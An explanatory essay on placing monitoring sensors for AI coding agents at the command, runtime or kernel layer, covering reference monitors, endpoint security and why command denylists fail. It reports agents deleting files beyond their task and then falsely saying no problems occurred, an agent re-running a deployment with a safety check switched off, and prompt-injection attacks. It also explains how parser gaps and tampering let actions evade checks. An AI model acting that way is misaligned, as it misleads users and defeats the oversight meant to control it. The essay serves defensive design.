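# Where to place sensors when monitoring AI agents: the command, the runtime or the kernel

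## How an AI agent's decision becomes an action, and where it can be watched

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, working in a loop towards a goal with little human input. Many agents now work directly on people's computers. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read files, write and run programs and install software, usually with the access rights of the person who started them, so a mistake can do as much damage as that person could. Anyone who deploys such an agent has good reason to want a record of what it did, and often a way to stop it. A sensor is the component that makes this record. It can read the text of the commands the agent issues, or it can sit inside either the program that runs the agent's code or the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every file, process and network operation on the machine.

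Asking an agent what it did is a poor substitute for watching what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

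### An example: the deleted photographs

Suppose a user keeps the code of a web shop in a folder called "shop" and asks an agent to tidy it up. Another folder, "shop-photos", is next to it, outside the project, and contains 400 product photographs in three subfolders, with no backup. The agent mistakes this second folder for a leftover and deletes it.

The case is invented but ordinary. Of the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% involved deletion and 42% involved harm outside the project. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a total or partial permanent loss. People are more likely to post about disasters, so these shares describe what users report and don't measure how often agents go wrong.

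In a controlled test, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents file-management tasks and counted the runs in which an agent removed a file that nobody had asked it to remove. Two open-source agents, smolagents and OpenHands, did this in 8% to 24% of runs, depending on the model. Such deletions were not rare, although the models date from 2025 and the count includes wrong guesses in one task that left the agent to work out which file did not belong.

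### From the model's output to the disk

A language model on its own produces only text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something. A call to run a command, for example, has fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. One instruction from the user can set off hundreds of rounds.

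At this stage, called the command layer, the deletion of "shop-photos" is a line of text containing the name of a deletion program, an option to include subfolders, and the folder's location. No photographs have been deleted yet. A sensor at this layer usually sits in the harness, because the harness handles every tool call.

What happens next depends on the tool. Harnesses have built-in tools for common jobs such as reading, editing and searching files, and because the harness implements these itself, it can check exactly which file each call will touch. For everything else the agent uses the shell, the program that reads commands typed at a terminal and starts the programs they name. The shell rewrites each command before acting on it, replacing an asterisk with a list of all matching files and a tilde with the location of the user's home folder. In one of the incidents that Zhong and colleagues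 collected, an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. The text of the command named the right file, but the shell replaced the tilde and the command deleted the user's home folder instead.

The program that the shell starts may be a finished tool such as rm, the standard deletion program on Unix-like systems, or an interpreter, which reads and executes code in a language such as Python. Agents write many small scripts, and in a script the deletion is one function call among others. Python's standard library has a function that, according to a Real Python tutorial, removes a folder and everything beneath it. The command that started the script may contain only the script's name. The call, with the folder's location filled in, exists only inside the running program, which is the runtime layer.

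Some runtimes have a built-in place for a sensor. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the design document for Python's audit hooks, describes a way for security tools to monitor the interpreter's actions from inside it. On Windows, the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) lets a program send content to security software for scanning before running it. The harness is also a running program, so a sensor inside it belongs to this layer too.

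Neither rm nor the Python interpreter can access the disk by itself. *Mechanism*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), explains that the processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted state called user mode. A program that tries to operate the disk directly in this state causes an error, and the operating system will probably end it. To use the disk, a program must instead make a system call. It puts the number of the service it needs, and details such as a file name, in an agreed place, then executes a special instruction that switches the processor into kernel mode and jumps to code the kernel set up when the machine started. The kernel checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns control to the program. Most operating systems offer a few hundred such calls. Without this arrangement, any program could read or overwrite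 the entire disk, regardless of file permissions.

At the kernel layer, deleting the folder takes 404 separate deletion requests. *Interlude* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021) shows that one system call removes a single file name and another removes a directory, but only an empty one. The deletion program therefore has to work from the bottom up, making 400 requests for the photographs, three for the emptied subfolders and one for "shop-photos" itself. Among these, it makes further requests to list the folders' contents. The kernel receives the same deletion requests whether they come from rm or a Python script.

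A sensor in the kernel can record these requests along with the process, or running program, that made each one. On Linux it often uses eBPF, a facility for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Since the kernel also starts every process, the sensor's records can be used to trace the deletion program back to the shell, and the shell back to the harness. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses these links between processes to separate an agent's activity from everything else on the machine. Network traffic also passes through the kernel, because opening a connection takes a system call.

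| Layer | Where the sensor sits | What exists of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Command | In the harness, before the shell interprets the line | A line of text naming a program and a folder |
| Runtime | Inside the program that executes the code | A function call with the folder's location filled in |
| Kernel | In the operating system, behind the system calls | 404 deletion requests, each tied to a process |

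The right-hand column does not show the user's wish to have the project tidied, which is in the conversation held by the harness. Zheng and colleagues call the distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions the semantic gap. In their example, an agent sets out to improve some code, reads a poisoned web page and plants a back door instead. A monitor in the application records that a script ran successfully, while a monitor of the system records a shell writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither shows that anything is wrong. Similarly, the 404 requests would look the same if the user had asked for "shop-photos" to be deleted.

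### Sensors, gates and sandboxes

A sensor has to record actions but doesn't have to be able to stop them. A gate decides whether to allow an action before it runs. A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whether or not anyone is watching.

A sensor alone lets the user find out when the photographs were deleted and which process deleted them, but it doesn't prevent the loss. A gate holds the command back while a person, a fixed rule or another model decides whether to allow it. *AgentWall* (2026), which proposes a gate for agents on personal computers, describes a very similar case in which an agent asked to clean up build files proposes a broader deletion than it needs. The gate either blocks the deletion or shows the user the exact action for approval. With a sandbox that permits changes only inside "shop", the deletion program starts normally but gets an error when it requests its first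 deletion.

Gates and sandboxes are easy to confuse because agent products present both under "permissions". *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, distinguishes what the agent can touch (the sandbox) from when it must ask (the gate). The slides list a common misunderstanding, that a rule against a deletion command means the agent can never delete the user's files. Such a rule applies to the tool call and doesn't limit the processes that an approved call starts, whereas the operating system enforces a sandbox on those processes too.

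Permission prompts and sandboxes both have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. Building or testing software often needs files or network access outside the sandbox, so users switch it off. A sandbox around "shop" also doesn't protect the files inside "shop", and it may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere need their own protection.

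One piece of software can play several of these roles, at any layer. Python's audit hooks let a tool monitor actions and optionally limit them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that runs in the Linux kernel and asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files. It also keeps deletions provisional until the user commits them, so the owner of "shop-photos" could decline to commit the deletion. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents themselves noticed and undid the damage once the filesystem showed them what their commands had changed.

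It still helps to consider sensors and gates separately when choosing where to place them, because a gate has to decide before the action runs, while a sensor's record is useful even if it arrives a second late. A gate also has to decide using only the information available at its position, so it has the same blind spots as a sensor placed there.

### Four reasons for the same deletion

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each could explain the loss of the photographs.

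- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. It sees clutter next to the project and clears that too.
- An honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far the action reaches. It believes "shop-photos" is a temporary copy that nothing else uses.
- Prompt injection: instructions hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, redirect it from the user's task to an attacker's.
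- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not then see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for it.

Overeager and mistaken agents issue their commands in plain text that any sensor can record. Judging those commands is hard because, as Anthropic puts it, "there's no hostile reasoning" to find. In a prompt injection, the attacker who planted the instructions wants to go unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack with planted text that had the agent send a system file to an outside server, disguised as a necessary build step. A misaligned model might itself have a reason to avoid the sensor.

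A sensor that works only if the agent takes the expected route can miss a well-meaning agent as well as a hostile one. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent's attempt to deploy software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with the check switched off. It wasn't concealing anything, but it went around the safeguard because the safeguard blocked its goal.

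Most of the reported harm is unconcealed. Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 of their 290 reports at least partly to the model taking a wrong action, 56 to instructions the model did not follow and 21 to prompt injection, with some reports in more than one group. I don't think this justifies ignoring attackers. In 8% of the cases where the user's awareness was known, the affected user never noticed, and those cases typically involved the theft of credentials. They are public only because security researchers described them.

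### What endpoint security adds

Most evidence about sensors that someone is trying to avoid comes from an older field, endpoint detection and response (EDR). An endpoint is a laptop, server or phone on an organisation's network, and EDR is security software that records activity on it and reacts to signs of attack. Usually, a program on each machine collects data and sends it to a central server, which analyses it and can send back commands, such as to end a process or disconnect the machine from the network. Chuvakin (2013) named the category "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response", and the shorter name was in common use by 2015. In October 2021 the White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt EDR faster (Young (2021), *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems*).

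EDR makers had to choose between placing sensors inside programs and in the kernel long before AI agents existed, and attackers have spent years looking for weaknesses in both places. That experience shows which assumptions about a sensor's position hold up against an attacker. It is less useful for the overeager agent, because EDR looks for signs of an intruder and the agent works under the user's own account with the user's own tools. EDR products may also collect too little data. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026), a set of US government requirements for such products, lists the minimum that they must collect: basic facts about the machine, logins, the start of each process, the libraries that processes load, and the names of files created. Recording other file events is optional, so a product could meet the requirements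 and keep no record of 404 deletions.

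## What makes a sensor's view reliable

If an EDR product doesn't record file deletions, a buyer can learn this from its specification, but other weaknesses are harder to find. A sensor may record an action but misinterpret it, or record it correctly and then lose the record. Even a perfect record may not show whether the user wanted the action. These failures involve different properties of a sensor, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

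### Five properties

A sensor has coverage if every relevant action passes through it. Checks inside an agent's tools often lack coverage. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that access checks applied to individual tools, not to the whole process. The shell could therefore still do what the file tool had refused to do. Likewise, a sensor in the file tool would record nothing if the agent deleted "shop-photos" with a shell command.

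A sensor has fidelity if it inspects what the machine executes. In the incident involving the file named with a tilde, even a perfect copy of the command would not have included the name of the folder that the agent deleted. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents that work in a terminal, runs each command in a temporary layer that keeps any changes apart from the real files. It traces the system calls and uses them, rather than the command's text, to work out what the command does.

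A record has meaning if it holds enough information to judge the action, which the list of 404 deletion requests does not. Sometimes each action is acceptable and only the combination does harm. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, describes an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and to email a business partner. If it reads the database and then sends an email, customers' personal data can leave the company.

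Tamper resistance means that the watched program cannot alter the sensor, its settings or its records. An agent's own log is weak in this respect because the agent under investigation writes it. Li and colleagues also found that all three coding agents, when they resumed a saved session, accepted a forged entry in the transcript as a message from the user.

Availability means the sensor keeps working and keeps its records when the machine is busy. A large software build can start thousands of processes in a short time and produce records faster than the sensor can store them. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured heavy losses of this kind in several research tools.

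It isn't always obvious which property has failed. If the log has no entry for the deletion of "shop-photos", the agent may have used a route without a sensor, erased the entry, or acted while the sensor was dropping records.

### The reference monitor

Two of the five properties go back to a problem that the US Air Force had around 1970. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusion that commercial systems could not safely be shared in this way. Their controls could contain accidents, but their designers had not expected attacks, and a hostile user might write a program that took over the operating system.

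The panel proposed building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what is allowed. The list can take the form of a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson gave three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

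1. It must be tamper proof, since anyone who can alter it can make its decisions worthless.
2. The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

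Anderson applied these requirements to a real computer, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware did not check every access. GCOS III could not serve as a reliable checking mechanism itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. It was also vulnerable to tampering, as several teams had already broken into it in tests.

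The requirements to be tamper proof and always invoked correspond to tamper resistance and coverage. The size requirement is meant to let people check that a mechanism has the properties its makers claim. Anderson's panel did not think attack tests could settle this. A team that fails to break in has shown only that it found no way in. Likewise, a sensor that passes a test today may still have weaknesses the testers missed.

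Researchers now use the same requirements to assess monitors for AI agents. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written into an agent's prompt meet none of the three. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, point out that a monitor attached to an agent's tools checks only the actions that go through those tools. It cannot check what a script does once the agent has written and run it, so whether the monitor covers everything depends on the agent's setup.

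A reference monitor, however, has no information about an action's purpose. It checks a list of who may do what, which is enough to stop a user without clearance from opening a secret file. An agent that deletes "shop-photos" has its user's full rights, so it would pass every check. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent influenced by injected instructions as a "confused deputy", an old term for a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority.

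### Monitors that misread what they watch

Fidelity and availability became prominent in the 1990s, when companies began to sell monitors that searched network traffic for signs of attack. Such a monitor reads copies of the packets (the small units in which data travels) and predicts what the receiving computer will do with them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) showed in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that these predictions were unreliable and that all four of the leading products they tested could be misled. Operating systems differ in how they treat faulty packets, and a computer that runs out of memory may discard a packet that the monitor has counted as delivered. The products' makers had assumed that the monitor and the receiving computer would interpret the same data in the same way.

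Some of these differences were simple errors in the monitors, which the makers could correct. Others were what Ptacek and Newsham call ambiguities, which a monitor can't resolve from the packet alone. It needs other information, such as which operating system the receiving computer runs. A check on the text of an agent's command has much the same problem. It has to predict what the shell will do with the line, and that can depend on the current folder, the files in it and the shell's settings.

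Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that a monitor that only observes traffic will "fail open", meaning that if it crashes or falls behind, the traffic continues without it. A system that fails closed stops the traffic instead. Anyone who puts a sensor on an AI agent must likewise choose whether to pause the agent when recording stops or let it continue unrecorded. The AARM specification does not allow gates to fail open.

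### A good view or a safe position

A sensor close to the activity usually has a better view, but it is also easier to attack. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes this trade-off for intrusion detectors. A detector on the computer itself has an excellent view of the software there, but an intruder who takes over the computer can blind the detector or make it send false reports. A detector elsewhere on the network survives the break-in, but it has to infer from traffic what is happening inside the computer, so an intruder can more easily evade it by disguising the activity.

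Garfinkel and Rosenblum wanted both advantages. They ran the monitored computer as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and put the detector outside it. From there, their prototype, Livewire, could inspect all of the virtual machine's memory, and an intruder inside the virtual machine could not reach Livewire. The prototype could also pause the virtual machine while the detector restarted after a fault.

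Livewire's view from outside the operating system was harder to interpret. It had access to memory pages and processor registers, while its users wanted to ask about processes and files. It needed an extra library to translate between them, based on how the operating system arranged its data. An intruder who couldn't reach the detector could still make the translation wrong by changing that arrangement. Garfinkel and Rosenblum made some use of the difference between the inside and outside views. One of their checks got a list of running processes from the operating system's ordinary tools, compared it with the contents of memory, and raised an alarm if the two disagreed.

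For AI agents the conflict between meaning and tamper resistance is sharper, because much of what an action means is in the conversation with the user. The AARM specification rates three positions as follows:

| Position of the check | Resistance to bypass | Visibility of what the action means | Knowledge of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | High | High | Limited |
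| Inside the agent's runtime | Medium | Very high | Full |
| Kernel | Very high | Low | None |

These ratings are the specification's judgement, not measurements, but the pattern is easy to explain. A component inside the harness can read the conversation directly, but a fault or malicious code in the harness can bypass that component. The kernel is better protected but has no access to the conversation.

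Passing the conversation to a protected monitor solves only part of this problem, because the monitor then depends on text from the system it is supposed to watch. Li and colleagues found that a language-model permission monitor received text that the agent controlled. Judging meaning also conflicts with Anderson's size requirement, because a filter that interprets language is much harder to test completely than a list of permitted operations. *AgentKernel* (2026), for example, proposes a "semantic reference monitor" that every interaction with the outside world must pass through, with several filters against injected instructions.

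Hempel and colleagues deal with this by limiting what the component that judges meaning can do. Their monitor, Kairos, runs outside the agent's virtual machine, and every lasting file change and network request must pass through it. Fixed rules decide most cases. If they can't settle a file change, Kairos keeps it provisional and lets the agent continue. A language model or a person then decides, using the user's task and the agent's later actions as evidence. In one example, an online guide has the agent install a script that runs each time someone saves a new version of the code. Legitimate guides include this step too, so the attack shows only when the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The language model can rule only on cases the fixed rules leave open, because it might be misled by what it reads.

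On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Kairos cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Agents completed 85.1% of legitimate tasks, against 82.7% without any defence. When Hempel and colleagues had Kairos refuse everything the rules couldn't settle, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but agents completed only 42.7% of legitimate tasks. In this test, judging meaning mainly kept the agent useful, while the fixed rules and the protected position provided the security. The result assumes that the agent doesn't disguise data to hide its origin. If it does, Kairos still controls everything that leaves the virtual machine but may approve the wrong things.

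Coverage can also conflict with availability, because a sensor that records more events has more to process and store. Livewire interrupted the virtual machine only for events that clearly indicated misuse, since interrupting it at every memory access would have slowed it badly. AgentSight discards events from unrelated processes inside the kernel. Even with this filtering, the prompt injection that Zheng and colleagues staged produced 521 events, which their software merged into 37 before a language model analysed them.

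### The argument for the kernel

The case for putting the sensor in the kernel rests on three premises:

1. Every action of the watched program passes through the kernel.
2. The watched program cannot reach the kernel.
3. What passes through the kernel is enough to judge the program's behaviour.

If all three premises hold, the kernel looks like the best place for a sensor. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives similar reasons why security companies work there: visibility across the whole system and protection even from attackers with administrator rights. Zheng and colleagues make the same two points about AI agents but reject the third premise, describing kernel events without the agent's instructions as "meaningless noise".

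The first premise is about coverage, and a harmful action that happens on another machine would be evidence against it. If an agent asks an online service to delete photographs stored there, the local kernel handles only a network message, usually an encrypted one. Even when an action does pass through the local kernel, a kernel sensor may miss it, because the sensor attaches to selected points and the action may pass through none of them. Houssel and colleagues found that tools differ widely in the points they select and that none of the tools they studied verifies that its selection is complete. Coverage would also be incomplete in practice if records were lost.

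Whether a monitored program can tamper with the kernel depends on its rights. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a kernel monitor for AI agents, assumes that the kernel is trustworthy and that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that moving a detector into the kernel "is not a panacea", because many operating systems let privileged users modify the kernel and kernels contain exploitable bugs. The clearest evidence against the second assumption would be cases where a program altered or disabled a kernel sensor while running with the rights that agents commonly have. A program might also leave the sensor intact but change a request after the sensor has inspected it, which would make the sensor's view inaccurate.

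The third premise is the hardest to test, since it depends on what the sensor's owner wants to judge. The kernel has enough information to enforce a rule that no process started by the agent may delete files outside "shop", but not to decide whether the user wanted a particular file inside "shop" deleted. Similarly, the AARM specification describes kernel monitoring as strong for actions that are always forbidden, but says that kernel monitoring alone cannot meet the specification. Refuting the premise for a given kind of harm would require wanted and unwanted runs whose kernel records are too similar to tell apart. A detector that made far fewer errors when given the user's request as well as the kernel's records would also count against the premise.

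Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need a comparison of each position's drawbacks. Microsoft published its account after a memory error in a kernel driver from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread crashes in July 2024. Kernel code can't simply fail and restart as an ordinary program can. On Linux, eBPF reduces this risk, and Houssel and colleagues rate its safety as good. The conclusion would be wrong if a sensor in another position, or a combination of sensors, caught more harmful actions with a similar level of crashes, delays and false alarms.

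## Matching the text of commands against lists

A check on the text of a command runs in the harness, so a fault in it may stop the agent but won't crash the whole machine, which is the main danger of a kernel sensor. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all include such a check. Before passing a command to the shell, the harness compares it with lists of patterns written by the user, the user's employer or the product's maker, and uses the result to allow or block it.

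### Deny, allow or ask

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe the arrangement that most of these agents share. The harness takes each proposed command through up to three steps:

1. If the command matches the denylist, the harness refuses it.
2. If it matches the allowlist, the harness runs it without asking.
3. If it matches neither, a person decides, or in some newer products a language model.

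Because the denylist comes first, a refusal overrides any permission. The details vary by product. Claude Code lets users write a third list, of commands it should always ask about. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks the lists in the order deny, ask, allow, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. A user who denies all of a program's commands therefore can't allow a single harmless one. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex applies the strictest decision when several rules match. Gemini CLI gives each rule a priority number, according to Google's *Policy engine*.

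The same word can also mean different things in different products. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that marking a command as "false" in the code editor VS Code only makes the editor ask before running it, although the setting looks like a refusal. Someone who takes the same list from one product to another may end up with weaker protection.

In all these products, the harness enforces the rules regardless of what the model has read or decided. Anthropic contrasts this with instructions in a prompt, which influence what the agent tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

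Chen and Lin call the denylist the "load-bearing" part of the arrangement. The allowlist exists to let commands through, and the third step, user approval, stops few commands because users approve nearly every request. That leaves the denylist to stop the commands that nobody should run.

### How a rule matches a command

Consider the command `git log --oneline main`. Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files, and this command prints a short list of past changes to the main version. It alters nothing, so a user might reasonably let the agent run it without asking. There are three common ways to write the rule:

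| Kind of rule | Pattern | Commands that match |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | `git log --oneline main` | Only this text |
| Prefix | `git log *` | Any command that begins with `git log` |
| Wildcard | `git * main` | Any git command that ends in `main` |

These patterns follow Claude Code's format, in which an asterisk stands for any text. The exact rule is the safest and the least convenient. If the agent leaves out `--oneline`, it gets a longer version of the same list, but the rule no longer matches and the user has to answer a prompt. The prefix rule matches the command with or without `--oneline`.

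The wildcard rule is much broader than it looks, because the asterisk takes the place of the word after `git`, and that word determines what the program does. The rule would permit commands that change the project's history as well as commands that print it. Claude Code shows a warning at startup if an allow rule has an asterisk in that position.

A space in a pattern can change which commands it matches. In Claude Code, `ls *` matches the command `ls`, which lists a folder's contents, but `ls*` also matches `lsof`, a different program. Codex avoids this problem by splitting the command into words and requiring each word in the pattern to equal the word in the same position in the command.

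### One operation, many commands

All of these rules test how a command is written. Chen and Lin formalize a rule as a function *r*(*c*, *a*), which takes a command *c* with its arguments *a* and returns true or false. A denylist refuses the command if any of its rules returns true. The definition does not refer to the machine that would run the command.

An operation, by contrast, is a change in the state of the machine. Chen and Lin define it as a function *o* that turns one state into another. If the file system is in state *s* before a command runs and in state *o*(*s*) afterwards, the command has performed the operation *o*. Deleting "shop-photos" is an operation in this sense because it removes the folder and its 400 photographs from the file system. The definition doesn't depend on which program made the change or how the agent wrote the command.

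Many different commands can perform the same operation, so a denylist fully blocks an operation only if its rules match every command that could perform it, with every set of arguments that would work.

The author of a list of refused commands wants to prevent some effect, such as the loss of a folder, but can only write patterns for the text of commands. The list therefore allows any command that matches none of the patterns, whether it is harmless or does damage in a way the author did not think of. An entry for "anything else that would delete this folder" would have to test the effect of the command, which a rule about text can't do.

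More research would narrow the gap but not close it, because the set of commands keeps growing. Installing software adds new ones, and an agent can write and run a script during a task that nobody could have listed in advance.

Chen and Lin examined 1,709 denylists from public projects on GitHub. Depending on the kind of file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that targeted it failed to block it completely. Completing a list would take, on average, 217 more commands for reading files and 54 more for deleting them. Chen and Lin inferred each list's purpose from the commands it refuses, without asking its author, so a list would count as a failure even if its author refused one familiar command only to stop an annoying habit of the agent's and knew that other commands could do the same thing. The figures don't measure how often agents use commands missing from the lists. Chen and Lin consider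 the figures, which exclude network activity, a lower bound.

Adding the missing commands could also block legitimate work, because many programs have several uses, only one of which is dangerous. Chen and Lin's analysis suggests that people leave some commands off their lists for this reason. A rule that refused only the dangerous use would have to describe the program's arguments, which are even harder to match reliably than program names.

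A gap in the denylist does harm only if the later steps also let the command through. The lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* show the instructor's own Claude Code settings, which allow every shell command except those matching about 20 patterns. These settings leave no third step for shell commands, so any command the patterns miss runs immediately. The instructor relies on habits such as keeping copies of his work elsewhere and reviewing changes to limit the damage, and he tells students not to start with this configuration.

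An allowlist with few entries is safer, because if a command is missing from the list, the user only has to take a moment to answer a prompt. But allow rules also check only the text of a command, and some programs exist to start other programs. A rule that allows one of these with any arguments allows everything it can start. Claude Code asks the user about some of these programs even when a prefix rule matches. For others, Anthropic advises users to write rules that name both the outer program and the command it runs.

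### When the checker and the shell disagree

Even a perfect list would have a problem, because the shell rewrites a line before running it, as the tilde example showed. The shell fills in tildes and wildcards, splits the line into separate commands, and replaces variables with the stored values they stand for. If one command is nested inside another, the shell runs the inner one and inserts its output.

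Sometimes the original command doesn't contain enough information for the checker to predict the result. If the agent issues a command to list a folder whose location is stored in a variable, the text includes the variable's name but not the folder's. The shell fills in the value later, so the checker can't correctly apply a rule about folders. Ptacek and Newsham found the same kind of ambiguity in network monitors.

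In other cases the text contains the necessary information, but the checker and the shell interpret it differently. The most serious differences are over where one command ends and another begins. If the checker finds one command where the shell finds two, it may approve the whole line based on the first command and never check the second. *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that versions of the AI code editor Cursor before 1.3 could run commands outside the user's allowlist without approval because of how the check handled such lines.

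Shells such as bash, zsh and fish also differ in syntax. Microsoft acknowledges that VS Code analyses zsh and fish commands using bash's grammar and can miss these differences. A checker may therefore be correct for a bash user but wrong for a zsh or fish user who types the same command.

### Parsing the line as the shell would

Agent makers have responded by parsing each command line before applying any rules. Claude Code splits the line into its commands, including nested ones. It runs the line without asking only if it can approve every part, and refuses the line if any part matches a deny rule. Before matching, it also removes certain outer programs, such as `timeout`, which runs another command with a time limit, so a rule that allows the project's tests still works when the agent puts a time limit on them.

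Codex splits a script into separate commands only when it consists of plain words joined by simple connectors. If the script uses variables, wildcards or other advanced features, Codex treats all of it as one command. A rule that permits `git log` therefore doesn't permit a complicated script that merely contains `git log`.

GitHub has published the rules for one such parser, which its Copilot tools use when deciding whether to allow a shell command. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* (2026) describes the procedure, which is easy to follow on a line that lists a folder with `ls` and passes the result to `sort`:

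1. Split the line at each connector, except where the connector is inside quotation marks or a nested command. This gives one part with `ls` and one with `sort`.
2. In each part, skip any settings of variables at the beginning, along with a few words that belong to the shell's own grammar.
3. Take the next word as the name of the command.
4. Remove duplicate names and check the rest against the rules. Here both `ls` and `sort` must pass.

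If the parser finds no name, the harness must refuse the line unless a rule permits that exact line. The specification warns developers that the parser doesn't handle all shell syntax and that they must not treat its output as proof that a command is safe. A program's name, after all, doesn't show what the program will do with its arguments.

An important part of these designs is failing closed, which means refusing the command or asking the user when the analysis fails. Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a line that might otherwise count as read-only, and always asks about lines longer than 10,000 characters. The reason is that a deny rule that fails to match may let the command run, while an allow rule that fails to match only causes an unnecessary prompt.

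Anthropic applies the same reasoning to rules about files. A file name can be a symbolic link, which points to a different file. Claude Code lets its file tools follow a link only if the user's rules allow both the link and the file it points to, and it blocks access if the rules deny either one. It also checks files that a shell command names as the destination for its output. These checks come closer to testing the operation itself, but they work only if the harness can identify which file the command will touch. Anthropic notes that they don't cover a script that opens files on its own.

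### Dropping broad rules and warning users

Better parsing doesn't help if the user has already allowed almost everything. Many people write broad allow rules to avoid constant prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews commands, but a command that matches an allow rule skips the review. When auto mode starts, Claude Code therefore drops rules that would permit arbitrary code, such as those allowing every shell command or any script in a language such as Python. Narrower rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force.

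To do this, Claude Code needs a list of the rules that are too broad. Like any denylist, that list can miss some, and Anthropic acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

In their documentation, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cursor tell customers not to treat a list of command patterns as a security boundary, meaning a limit that a maker intends to hold even against someone who is trying to cross it. Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile" and writes that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft describes automatic approval in the terminal as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* uses nearly the same words about its allowlist, and Cursor's *Agent Security* extends the warning to all the modes in which its agent can run commands without asking. The companies recommend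 adding a sandbox or other controls.

### Cursor's retirement of its denylist

Cursor went further and withdrew its denylist. In the summer of 2025, a user called positron complained in the Cursor forum thread *Executes commands without permission* that the agent had deleted a file without authorisation. Cursor asked the user to compare the command with the allowlist and added that the "denylist is being deprecated", but gave no reason. Backslash Security, which had published weaknesses in the denylist, says Cursor removed it because of those findings.

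Cursor's *Run Modes* now offers three modes: one uses an allowlist, one has a model review commands that are neither on the allowlist nor in a sandbox, and one runs everything. None includes a general denylist that users can fill in.

Cursor can still refuse commands based on their text. A separate setting stops the agent from deleting files automatically, including with `rm`. Customers can also add hooks, small programs of their own that run at set points in the agent's work and can block a command. One example in Cursor's documentation refuses any command that contains the word "git". This is a denylist with one entry, and it has the same limits as the feature Cursor withdrew. But customers have to write it themselves, and may be less likely to mistake it for a guarantee from Cursor.

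Google, by contrast, still lets Gemini CLI users refuse any command that begins with certain words. According to its *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, Google has deprecated an older setting for excluding commands and directs users to the newer policy engine to do this.

### What text matching does well

Some of Cursor's users wanted the denylist back. One of them, in *Lack of denylist will bite someone sooner or later*, pointed out that without it, anyone who wants to exclude two git commands has to allow all the others individually. Another, in *Huge fan of "allowlist" terminal (NOT sandbox!)*, wanted to stop the agent from ever publishing code with `git push`. The agent often ignored this user's written instructions not to. Both users wanted to guard against an agent's mistakes, and their requests make sense for that purpose.

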